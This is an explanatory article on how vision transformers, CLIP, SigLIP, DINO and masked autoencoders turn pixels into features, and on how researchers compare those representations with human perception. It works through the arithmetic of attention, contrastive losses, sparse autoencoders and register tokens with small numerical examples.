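# How image generators and vision encoders represent pictures, and how this differs from human perception

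## What does it mean to ask whether a model sees a picture as people do?

Vision encoders and image generators are neural networks, which are programs that do arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by trial and correction. A vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that another system can use, such as a chatbot that answers questions about photographs. An image generator produces a picture, usually from a written description. Both represent pictures in a numerical form that no engineer designed, and computer scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists have spent more than a decade comparing that form with human vision. The differences matter in practice because a network that labels photographs as accurately as people do may still fail on pictures that people find easy. Some owners of pictures have also tried to use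 such differences to keep generators from imitating their work.

### From colour values to features

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many vision networks take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The network receives only these numbers, and in a photograph of a cat on a sofa, nothing in them marks where the cat ends and the sofa begins. Moving the camera by a centimetre changes a large share of the numbers, though a person would hardly see a difference, while pasting a wasp onto the cat's nose changes very few of them and a person notices at once.

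A network works through the array in layers. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the basic unit, the neuron, as a weighted sum. The neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function. One common function replaces negative totals with zero. With inputs 2, 3 and 0.5 and weights 0.5, −1 and 2, the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the neuron's output is 0. The inputs are colour values in the first layer and the previous layer's outputs in each later layer.

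A network's representation of a picture at a given layer is the full list of numbers it computes for the picture at that layer. Each layer has its own representation, so a claim about "the model's representation" is unclear unless it names the layer. A feature is one of these numbers, or a fixed combination of several (called a direction), that encodes a property of the picture, such as a slanted edge, fur, or the presence of a wheel.

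The weights come from training. For each training picture, a formula compares the network's output with the wanted output and returns a number, the loss, which is large when the output is far off. For a network that assigns labels, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. On a picture of a cat, a probability of 0.9 for "cat" gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this over many pictures. The method requires the network to compute a differentiable function of its input, meaning that the slopes exist, a property that Krizhevsky and his co-authors stress.

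The same calculation also works with the weights held fixed and the picture allowed to vary. It then gives a slope for each of the 150,528 colour values, so anyone with access to the network can see which values to raise and which to lower to change the output. No comparable procedure exists for a human observer.

### Classifiers, encoders and generators

A classifier assigns a picture to one of a set of categories. The standard set has 1,000 categories and comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier's last layer produces one score per category, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. Most comparisons between models and people have used classifiers, because an experimenter can give both the same task.

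A vision encoder outputs a representation of the picture rather than a label. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and pass information between them through an operation called attention. A language model connected to an encoder usually receives the encoder's output instead of the pixels, so it has no access to any detail the encoder drops, however capable it is.

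The question of whether a model sees a picture as people do needs more care with image generators, because in their most familiar use they receive no picture. Most are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps. When a user types "a fox in the snow", only text and noise go in. The question applies when a generator does receive pictures. In training, it receives noisy copies of photographs, and the loss measures how well it removes the noise. In fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training, it receives a small set of pictures, such as one artist's drawings. In editing, the user supplies a photograph and asks for a change to it. Researchers can also put a photograph through a finished generator just to record the generator's internal numbers. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) does this and compares the numbers with human judgements of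 the same photographs.

### Three things an experimenter can measure

*Can you hear me now?* (2020), a paper on comparisons of human and machine perception, opens with the question of how anyone can know when a machine and a person perceive something in the same way. One experiment can't settle this because "perceive" covers too much. But experimenters can record three things about any observer, human or network: which pictures it gets right or wrong, which it treats as similar, and which small changes to a picture alter its response.

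A count of right answers is not enough for the first of these. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that two observers can reach the same accuracy with very different strategies, and they look at whether the errors fall on the same pictures. Suppose that two observers each label 80 pictures out of 100 correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so chance alone gives agreement on 68. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

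κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two are each right on 80 of 100 pictures and miss the same 20, κ is 1. If they are just as accurate but have no misses in common, they agree on only 60 pictures, and κ is (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25.

Geirhos and his co-authors applied the measure to pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people, but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) later put confidence intervals on such results in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They found that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but that many reported differences between networks are too small for the data to confirm. If both observers make no errors, the formula for κ divides by zero, so experimenters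 use distorted or unnatural pictures and have to take care that the test is fair. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found that one reported difference in object recognition disappeared when they tested people and networks under more equal conditions.

For similarity, the most common experiment is the odd-one-out test, in which a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. A network has no button to press, so the experimenter derives its answer from its representations, generally by cosine similarity. This measure treats each representation as an arrow from the origin and asks how nearly two arrows point the same way:

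cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, and each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. The pair of pictures with the highest value counts as the most similar, and the third picture is the odd one out.

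### One label, different answers

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes an example from research at Google DeepMind that uses photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. For most vision models, the odd one out is the cat, a result Lampinen and Greff attribute to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

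A toy example shows how this can happen in a classifier that labels all three photographs correctly. Suppose its second-to-last layer has only two features, the first for signs of a furry mammal and the second for the colour and texture of the background. The fox is (3, 4), the starfish is (0, 5) and the cat is (5, 0), so each arrow has length 5. The cosine is (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / 25 = 0.8 for the fox and starfish, and (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.6 for the fox and cat, so the cat is the odd one out. Now suppose the first feature is doubled for all three photographs.

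| Pair | Cosine with the original features | Cosine with the first feature doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fox and cat | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Starfish and cat | 0 | 0 |

The starfish is now the odd one out, as it is for people. But if the last layer's weights on the first feature are halved, every score and probability stays the same as before, for these three photographs and any others. Two classifiers can therefore give every picture the same label but differ in which pictures they represent as alike, because the labels do not determine the scale of each property in the representation.

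The third measurement can again show a difference between the person and the classifier. Someone with access to the classifier can use the slopes for the colour values to compute an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the picture that alters the model's output. A person sees no difference between the original cat photograph and the altered copy and labels both "cat", but the classifier may label the altered copy as something else. Comparing only their labels for the original photograph would not have revealed this difference, because both labelled it "cat".

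Conversely, a change that looks enormous to a person can leave a model's numbers almost unchanged. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Feather and colleagues tested more than a dozen network designs. They took a photograph, chose a layer, and computed a new picture whose numbers at that layer matched the photograph's. Then they asked people to sort the new pictures into 16 categories. People could still recognize something in the pictures matched at an early layer, but those matched at a deep layer looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. Training on adversarially altered pictures reduced this difference between models and people more than the other remedies they tried, but did not eliminate it.

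*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested how often a wide range of networks agreed with people about which of three photographs was the odd one out, using photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Guessing would produce 33% agreement, and the ceiling is about 67% because people often disagree with one another. Across the networks, accuracy at labelling ImageNet pictures hardly predicted agreement with people about similarity (a correlation of 0.099). Applying a learned linear transformation to the existing features, a richer version of the doubling in the toy case, raised agreement substantially. At least part of the disagreement therefore came from how the networks weighted properties already present in their features.

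Cosine similarity is a crude stand-in for human judgement because it gives each pair one fixed value, the same for fox and cat as for cat and fox. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. DT Next's *Vision gap*, a newspaper article by researchers in visual perception, gives the example of a coffee mug. For someone packing a box, the mug's size matters most, but for someone filling a cupboard, it belongs with the other drinkware. The layer of a network that best matches human judgements also varies with the kind of similarity people judge. Muttenthaler and his co-authors found the best match with odd-one-out choices in the last layers, but in earlier studies, where people judged how far a distorted copy departed from its original, the middle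 layers of small networks matched best.

### What the measurements leave open

Two observers could agree on all three counts and still work in different ways. Geirhos and his co-authors give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always return the same result. They argue that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

None of the three measurements settles whether a network has any subjective experience when it processes a picture. A similar question arises about people, and Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, trace it to John Locke, who wondered whether one could find out that two people experienced colour differently. There is no agreed test for machines, and *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) argues that neither a system's behaviour nor its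 architecture is sufficient evidence alone. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, calculated how credible consciousness in current language models would be under different assumptions, and got values from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn against reading that range as an empirical estimate.

An experiment on colour shows that agreement with people about how colours look can be a poor test of whether something sees. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita and colleagues (2023) had people rate how different the two colours in a pair looked, using pairs drawn from 93 colours. They asked an early version of GPT-4 for the same ratings, giving it only the colours' codes as text. An algorithm then matched the people's colours to the model's from the ratings alone,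 without their names, and paired 91.4% correctly, where chance would give about 1%. The model had presumably drawn on what people write about colours. When people with red-green colour blindness were compared with people with typical colour vision, only 7.5% of the colours were matched correctly, although both groups can see.

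## How does a vision transformer turn pixels into features?

The vision transformer adapts the transformer, a network first built for translating text, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer receives a sentence as a row of tokens, each a list of numbers that stands for a word or part of a word, and repeatedly updates every token with information from the others. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut pictures into squares and fed the squares to a nearly unchanged transformer in place of words.

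### From pixels to tokens

The photograph has 224 × 224 pixels. The network divides it into 14 rows of 14 square patches, or 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and the network arranges these 768 numbers in one list. Together, the 196 lists contain all 150,528 colour values in the photograph, so no information has been lost at this point.

The network then multiplies each list by a matrix of learned weights, and the result is the patch's token. A token in the "Base" model also happens to have 768 numbers, but the "Large" model turns the same patch into 1,024. Each number in the token is a weighted sum of the patch's colour values. If the weights are positive for the upper half of the patch and negative for the lower half, the sum is large for a patch that is bright above and dark below, such as the top edge of a dark sofa against a pale wall. All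 196 patches go through the same matrix, so an edge gives the same number in any patch if it falls at the same place within the patch.

Vision transformers use patches instead of single pixels to reduce computation. Attention compares every token with every other, so one token per pixel would mean 50,176 tokens and about 2.5 billion comparisons each time. Using patches cuts this to 196 tokens and 38,416 comparisons. Smaller patches give finer features but slow the network down. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) found that a Base model processed 312 pictures a second with 16-pixel patches and 63 with 8-pixel patches.

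Attention does not depend on the order of the tokens, so shuffling the 196 tokens would not change the update each one receives. The network therefore adds to each token a second list of 768 numbers, called a position embedding, which depends only on the patch's position. The network also learns these embeddings in training, and at the start they contain no information about rows and columns. For example, they don't indicate that patch 15, the first in the second row, is directly below patch 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches close together had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column.

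"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also reports results for a Base model trained without position information. A simple classifier fitted to the model's features, using five labelled pictures per ImageNet category, reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 64.2% when the model had position embeddings. The patches apparently provide most of the information this test requires, whatever their arrangement, although a network could in principle recover some of the arrangement from edges that continue from one patch to the next.

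Finally, the network puts an extra token, called the class token, in front of the others to summarise the picture. It starts as the same learned list of numbers for every picture and gathers information from the patches layer by layer. Its final state is used to represent the whole picture. There are now 197 tokens with 768 numbers each, or 151,296 numbers in all, slightly more than the photograph had colour values. Size alone therefore doesn't force any loss of detail unless a system uses only the class token, which has to represent the whole picture in 768 numbers.

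### One attention step, with numbers

To update a token, an attention layer computes three shorter lists from each token by multiplying it by three learned matrices. These lists are the token's query, key and value. For the patch with the cat's ear, the layer compares the ear's query with the key of every token, including the ear's own. The better a key matches, the larger the weight of that token's value in the average that forms the update. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation for all tokens at once:

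Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ is a table of the dot products of every query with every key. Softmax raises e to the power of each entry, then divides each result by its row's total, so that every row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1.

This example uses three tokens, one each for the cat's ear, a patch of fur on its back, and a patch of sofa. Each key has four numbers, so √d = 2, and the ear's query is (2, 0, 1, 0). We assume that the first number in each value records signs of an animal and the second records signs of furniture.

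| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (6, 2) |
| Fur | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| Sofa | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 8) |

The weighted average of the values is (8.12, 1.21). The ear patch's own value, (6, 2), was weaker evidence of an animal, and most of the increase comes from the fur. Another learned matrix expands this average to the full length of a token, and the layer adds the result to the ear's existing token.

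Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, the weights in the example would be 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016. Real keys have more than four entries, and if these behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, the dot products have variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a range where its slopes are tiny, so training makes little progress.

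A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The Base model has 12 heads per layer, each with keys of 64 numbers. Having several heads lets a layer collect different kinds of information from different places in the image, rather than blend everything into a single average.

### How repeated layers mix near and far

After attention, a small two-layer network processes each token separately. The Base model repeats this pair of steps 12 times, the Large model 24 times. If z is the set of tokens that enters a layer, the layer computes

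z′ = attention(norm(z)) + z

z″ = network(norm(z′)) + z′

where "norm" rescales each token to a standard range and z″ goes on to the next layer.

Information can pass between patches indirectly. If the ear's token takes in information from the fur in one layer, a whisker token that gives weight to the ear in the next layer also picks up some of that information. Any two patches can also exchange information directly within a single layer, however far apart they are. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, by contrast, each step combines only neighbouring positions, so opposite corners of a picture can affect each other only after many steps.

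Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far information travels across a picture. For 128 pictures, they averaged the distance between each patch and all others, weighted by attention. In the early layers, some heads attended to most of the picture and others mainly to patches near the one they were updating. The distance grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads drew on patches across the whole picture. As a result, the final token at the ear's position contains information about more than the ear.

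A vision transformer needs more training data than a convolutional network because it has to learn nearly all spatial relations from examples, while a convolutional network has the importance of neighbouring pixels built in. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the Large model was less accurate than the Base model (76.5% against 77.9%). With 303 million pictures from a private Google collection, the Large model was more accurate (87.1% against 84.2%). One small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar computation when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better on 90 million or more.

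### Training with category labels

Before training, the model's matrices hold random numbers, and the same architecture can learn very different features depending on the loss. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put a classifier on top of the summary token and trained the model with the standard classification loss, whose gradients pass back through every layer to the patch matrix.

A feature lowers this loss only if it helps to separate the categories. A photograph of a cat facing left has the same label as one of the same cat facing right, so the loss doesn't favour a feature for direction. Caron and colleagues object that a label reduces a picture's content to one concept from a fixed list. Their alternative and two others instead take the training signal from captions, a second view of the same picture, or missing parts of the picture.

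### Matching pictures to captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. The researchers first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because one photograph can have many different captions. They switched to the easier task of matching each caption to its picture.

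CLIP has an encoder for pictures and another for text, and both produce lists of the same length. Training takes N pairs at a time, computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption, and multiplies the similarities by a learned number t. Calling the result for picture i and caption j sᵢⱼ, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

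The first logarithm is of the probability of the right caption for a given picture, and the second is of the probability of the right picture for a given caption. The loss is contrastive because each matching pair's contribution depends on how it compares with the mismatches. Suppose N is 2 and the cosines are as follows.

| | "a cat on a sofa" | "a dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the cat | 0.3 | 0.2 |
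| Picture of the dog | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With t = 10, the cat picture scores 3 with its own caption and 2 with the other. Its own caption therefore has a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. The dog picture's caption has a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Down the columns, which compare each caption with both pictures, the matching picture has a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13 in both cases. The four losses average about 0.15. The training step then moves the cat picture towards its caption and away from the other, and can use any property that the words distinguish, here the animal or the setting. CLIP's actual batches contained 32,768 pairs, or over a billion combinations, so the features had to support much finer distinctions.

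Cosines this low are realistic even for matching pairs, because pictures and captions tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space. *BiCLIP* (2026) reports this gap for CLIP and its successor SigLIP.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the comparison across a batch with a separate yes-or-no question for each combination. This is SigLIP, from Google DeepMind. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), its loss is

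L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t cᵢⱼ + b) )

where cᵢⱼ is the cosine, zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, and b is a learned number. With t = 10 and b = −2.5, the cat picture and its caption score 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which costs 0.47. The cat picture with the dog caption scores −0.5, on the correct side of zero, and also costs 0.47. The dog picture costs 0.20 with each caption, so the total is 1.35, and dividing by N gives 0.68. CLIP's loss would stay the same if all four cosines rose by 0.1, because only the differences matter to it. SigLIP's loss would change, since it sets a threshold, in this case a cosine of 0.25, that true pairs should exceed and mismatches should not.

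The number b also keeps the wrong captions from dominating the loss at the start of training. In a batch of 32,768, each picture has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. If all cosines were 0 and there were no b, each wrong caption would add 0.69 to the loss. Together they would add about 22,700 and far outweigh the right caption. Zhai and colleagues start b at −10, which reduces that total to about 1.5, while the right caption adds 10. In their experiments, the new loss did better than CLIP's for batches under about 16,000 pairs, and the difference faded for larger batches.

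Captions limit what this kind of training can teach. The English SigLIP models in those experiments kept at most 16 text tokens per caption, so any later detail had no effect. Both losses also treat every other image's caption in the batch as wrong. If two photographs of cats on sofas fall into the same batch, training pushes each away from a caption that also describes it.

### Agreement between views of one picture

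The method of Caron and colleagues, DINO, needs neither labels nor text. It cuts several crops out of one photograph, two large ones that each typically cover more than half of it and several small ones, and alters their colours and sharpness at random. Two copies of the network then process the crops. The copy called the student receives all of them, and the copy called the teacher receives only the large ones. Each copy ends in a list of probabilities over a fixed number of slots, which have no names and correspond to no human categories. The loss is the cross-entropy

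H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

with p from the teacher and q from the student, for two different crops. For a given p, it is lowest when q equals p. If the student's crop shows only the ear and the teacher's shows most of the cat, the loss falls when the ear leads to the same output as the cat.

Gradient steps change only the student. The teacher's weights follow slowly, as a moving average:

teacher ← λ · teacher + (1 − λ) · student

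λ starts at 0.996, so at first each step moves the teacher's weights 0.4% of the way toward the student's. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher produced better features than the student throughout training. They compare this to the benefit of averaging several models.

The student and teacher networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every picture. To prevent this, DINO adjusts the teacher's output in two ways. It subtracts a running average, which stops one slot from dominating but by itself would encourage equal probabilities everywhere. It also sharpens the probabilities to balance that effect.

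Caron and colleagues tested the finished features without further training. They gave each ImageNet picture the label favoured by the most similar pictures in a labelled collection, and a small model reached 78.3% accuracy. Training randomly changes the pictures' colours, so an output that depended on the exact tint of the fur would raise the loss. The encoder may still keep the tint, for instance in the patch tokens, because the loss applies to a small extra network on top of the summary token.

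### Filling in missing patches

Exact colours matter much more to a masked autoencoder (MAE), which is trained to rebuild hidden parts of a picture. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed 75% of the patches at random, leaving 49 of the 196. The encoder processes only these 49, so each attention operation makes one sixteenth of the usual comparisons. A smaller network, the decoder, then receives the encoder's tokens and a placeholder for each gap, and predicts the missing colour values. The loss is the average squared difference between predicted and true values, calculated only on the hidden patches (*Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, 2025).

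Language models that learn by filling in gaps are typically trained with only about 15% of the text hidden. Pictures need a much higher share hidden because neighbouring pixels are so alike. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains that with few gaps, a network could fill each one by extending the colours around it, without recording anything about objects. If most of a cat is hidden, the network has to recognise the cat from an ear and a paw to make a good guess at its back. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a "Huge" model this way, and it reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet after a second round of training with labels.

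Later methods combine several objectives. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, trained mainly on 1.7 billion pictures selected from public Instagram posts. Its training uses the agreement loss for whole pictures and a second loss for masked patches, in which the model predicts the teacher's features at those patches instead of their colours.

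The two losses can conflict. As training continued, the summary token became steadily better for classification, but after about 200,000 steps the patch tokens became worse for segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a picture belong to which object. The patch tokens had grown more similar to the summary token and less specific to their own locations. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with a further loss, Gram anchoring:

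L = ‖ X Xᵀ − G Gᵀ ‖²

X holds the patch tokens, each scaled to length 1, and G holds the tokens that an earlier version of the network gives for the same picture. X Xᵀ is the table of cosines between all pairs of patches, G Gᵀ is the corresponding table for the earlier version, and the loss adds up the squared differences between the two. The tokens may change as long as their similarities to each other stay the same. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps. However, the loss does not protect every kind of local detail. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that its effects varied with the size of the network and with the model that supplied the reference tokens. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues argue for another objective, generating pictures.

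### From the encoder to a language model

A chatbot that answers questions about photographs usually takes the encoder's patch tokens, all 196 of them in the running example. They have the wrong length for the language model, and the language model has never encountered numbers of this kind. A connector between the two converts them. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) sets out the standard arrangement:

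V = encoder(picture)

Z = connector(V)

input = [Z, text tokens]

In the simplest case, the connector is one learned matrix, called a projection layer. If the language model's tokens have 4,096 numbers each, a 768 × 4,096 matrix converts each patch token to that length. A question of 12 text tokens and the 196 patch tokens then make an input of 208 tokens, and the language model's attention layers let the text tokens use information from the patch tokens. The system is trained on pictures with questions and answers, using the same loss as for category labels but with the correct next token in place of the correct category. The slopes are computed back through the language model to the connector, so the connector learns to produce patch tokens that the language model can use, whether or not they resemble any particular word.

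Developers often freeze the encoder during this training, keeping its weights fixed. *MS-Resampler* (2026) notes that the connector then determines what visual information reaches the language model and how many tokens it takes up. Some connectors merge patches to save computing time. A frozen encoder keeps the features it learned from its original objective. If caption matching never favoured a feature for which way a cat faces, later training on questions cannot add it to the encoder.

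Most image encoding now uses descendants of the original methods. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) lists CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 as general-purpose encoders for tasks from classification to robotics. Language models that take images usually use CLIP or SigLIP. *Firebolt-VL* (2026), for example, is built on SigLIP. SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, two encoders of the same type from 2025, learned from more than 40 billion pairs of pictures and text, about a hundred times as many as CLIP. Few users run the full DINOv3. *UltraBench 2* (2026), which tests encoders on ultrasound scans, uses smaller networks trained to imitate it, including one with 86 million weights, the same number as the 2020 Base model.

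Some systems now have no separate encoder. They pass the patches to the language model after little more than the first matrix multiplication, and the language model's layers have to learn the rest. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) studies how such systems improve with size and data. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) cites one of them, Tuna-2, whose paper claims in its title that pixel embeddings "beat vision encoders". *Vision Inference Former* still describes an encoder, connector and language model as the prevalent design.

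## What do an encoder's features keep, and what do they lose?

The 768 numbers in a patch token have no labels, so researchers must experiment to find out what they represent. The most common tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the picture from the encoder's representation while the encoder's own weights stay fixed. If a probe that computes only weighted sums can predict a patch's position from its token, the token holds that position in an easily readable form. This does not show that the encoder, or a chatbot connected to it, uses the information. A probe can also fail because it is too simple to extract information that the token does contain.

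A probe also tests only for properties that the experimenter thought of. Researchers can instead start from a feature, pass many pictures through the encoder, and look at those for which the feature is highest. If they all contain wheels, the feature probably records wheels. Often, though, the same feature is high for several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network records more properties than it has numbers, so each number helps record many of them.

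### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to CLIP and to DINOv2, the successor to DINO. In its standard form, the calculation is

f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x is a token, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is the long list, and x̂ is the token rebuilt from it. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce the loss L, which rises if the rebuilt token is inaccurate or if the entries of f add up to a large total. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

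Suppose x is (3, 3) and D contains three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder could rebuild x with values of 3 and 3 on the first two directions, or with 4.24 on the diagonal alone. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.6 for the first version and 0.42 for the second, so training favours the single feature. If many pictures produce tokens along that diagonal, the autoencoder tends to learn a feature for it.

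In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues compared six encoders. They used a variant that has no penalty and keeps only the 38 highest entries for each token. For most of the encoders, it turned 768 numbers into 7,680 features. They then fitted a classifier to each encoder and multiplied each feature's value by the slope of the category's score. The feature with the highest product contributed most to the label, and they found DINOv3's main feature for "traffic light" this way. To show people what such a feature records, they used the photographs that raised it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and an artificial picture computed to maximize it.

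The method has weaknesses with CLIP, whose features are supposed to cover both pictures and text. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites earlier work in which most sparse features responded to only one of the two. It instead builds sparsity into CLIP's training, and reports features that respond to both while the model stays competitive on other tasks.

### Background patches that store the whole picture

A token starts with only its patch's colours and position. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) used probes to test how much of this local detail remains after many rounds of attention in a 40-layer version of DINOv2. Most tokens still contained a good deal about their own patch at the end. But around layer 15, a small group began to separate from the rest, and by the output about 2% of tokens had a norm (the length of the token's vector) roughly ten times that of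 the others. These outliers mostly lay in patches that resembled their neighbours, such as a plain wall behind a sofa.

| What a probe read from one token | Ordinary token | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Colours of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the picture (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car in the picture (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

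A token from plain background could thus be much more useful for identifying a car than an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to detect redundant patches, discard their contents and reuse the tokens to store information about the whole picture. Only the three largest of the six model sizes they examined had outliers, and these appeared only after a third of the training.

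The lost patches are a problem for tasks such as segmentation that need an accurate map of the picture. Darcet and colleagues therefore added a few extra tokens, called registers, which take part in attention but do not stand for any patch. Networks trained with registers had no outliers. On one test set, a method that uses DINOv2's features to find objects without labels improved from 35.3 to 55.4 with registers, but the same method got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP (38.8 to 37.1).

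This remedy requires retraining the network from the start. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in an already trained network, a Base-sized OpenCLIP, to fewer than ten neurons in layer 6. They could move the outliers anywhere in the picture, even into the shape of a heart, by copying those neurons' highest value to chosen patches and setting the neurons to zero elsewhere. They then moved the outliers out of the picture and into an extra token whose starting values were all zero.

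In DINOv2, this untrained register raised the segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as with trained registers. Simply switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. The network apparently has to store this information somewhere, but it doesn't have to be trained with registers.

How common outliers are depends partly on the definition. Darcet and colleagues counted tokens with a norm above 150. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead takes the top 2% in each model, so every model has outliers and the question is whether they behave differently from other tokens. Some newer systems also give registers a specific function. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several pictures together, uses them to pass information between pictures.

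### Can people tell what a feature records?

To test whether people understand a feature, researchers usually show them pictures that raise it and pictures that don't, then ask which of two new pictures would raise it more. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this test by replacing the pictures that raise the feature with ones ranked in the middle by how much they raise it, which contain little information about it. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer because they could still rule out one of the answers. In an earlier comparison, ResNet-50 had been rated easier to interpret than the vision transformer, but subtracting these baselines from the models' scores reversed the order.

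In their own two tests, people had no wrong answer to rule out. In one, participants studied a feature and then clicked on a new picture where they thought it would be active. Their clicks were scored from 0 to 100, with chance at 50. In the other, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and a language encoder measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

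| Encoder | Training signal | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four newer encoders scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labels. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so people can think they understand a feature when they don't.

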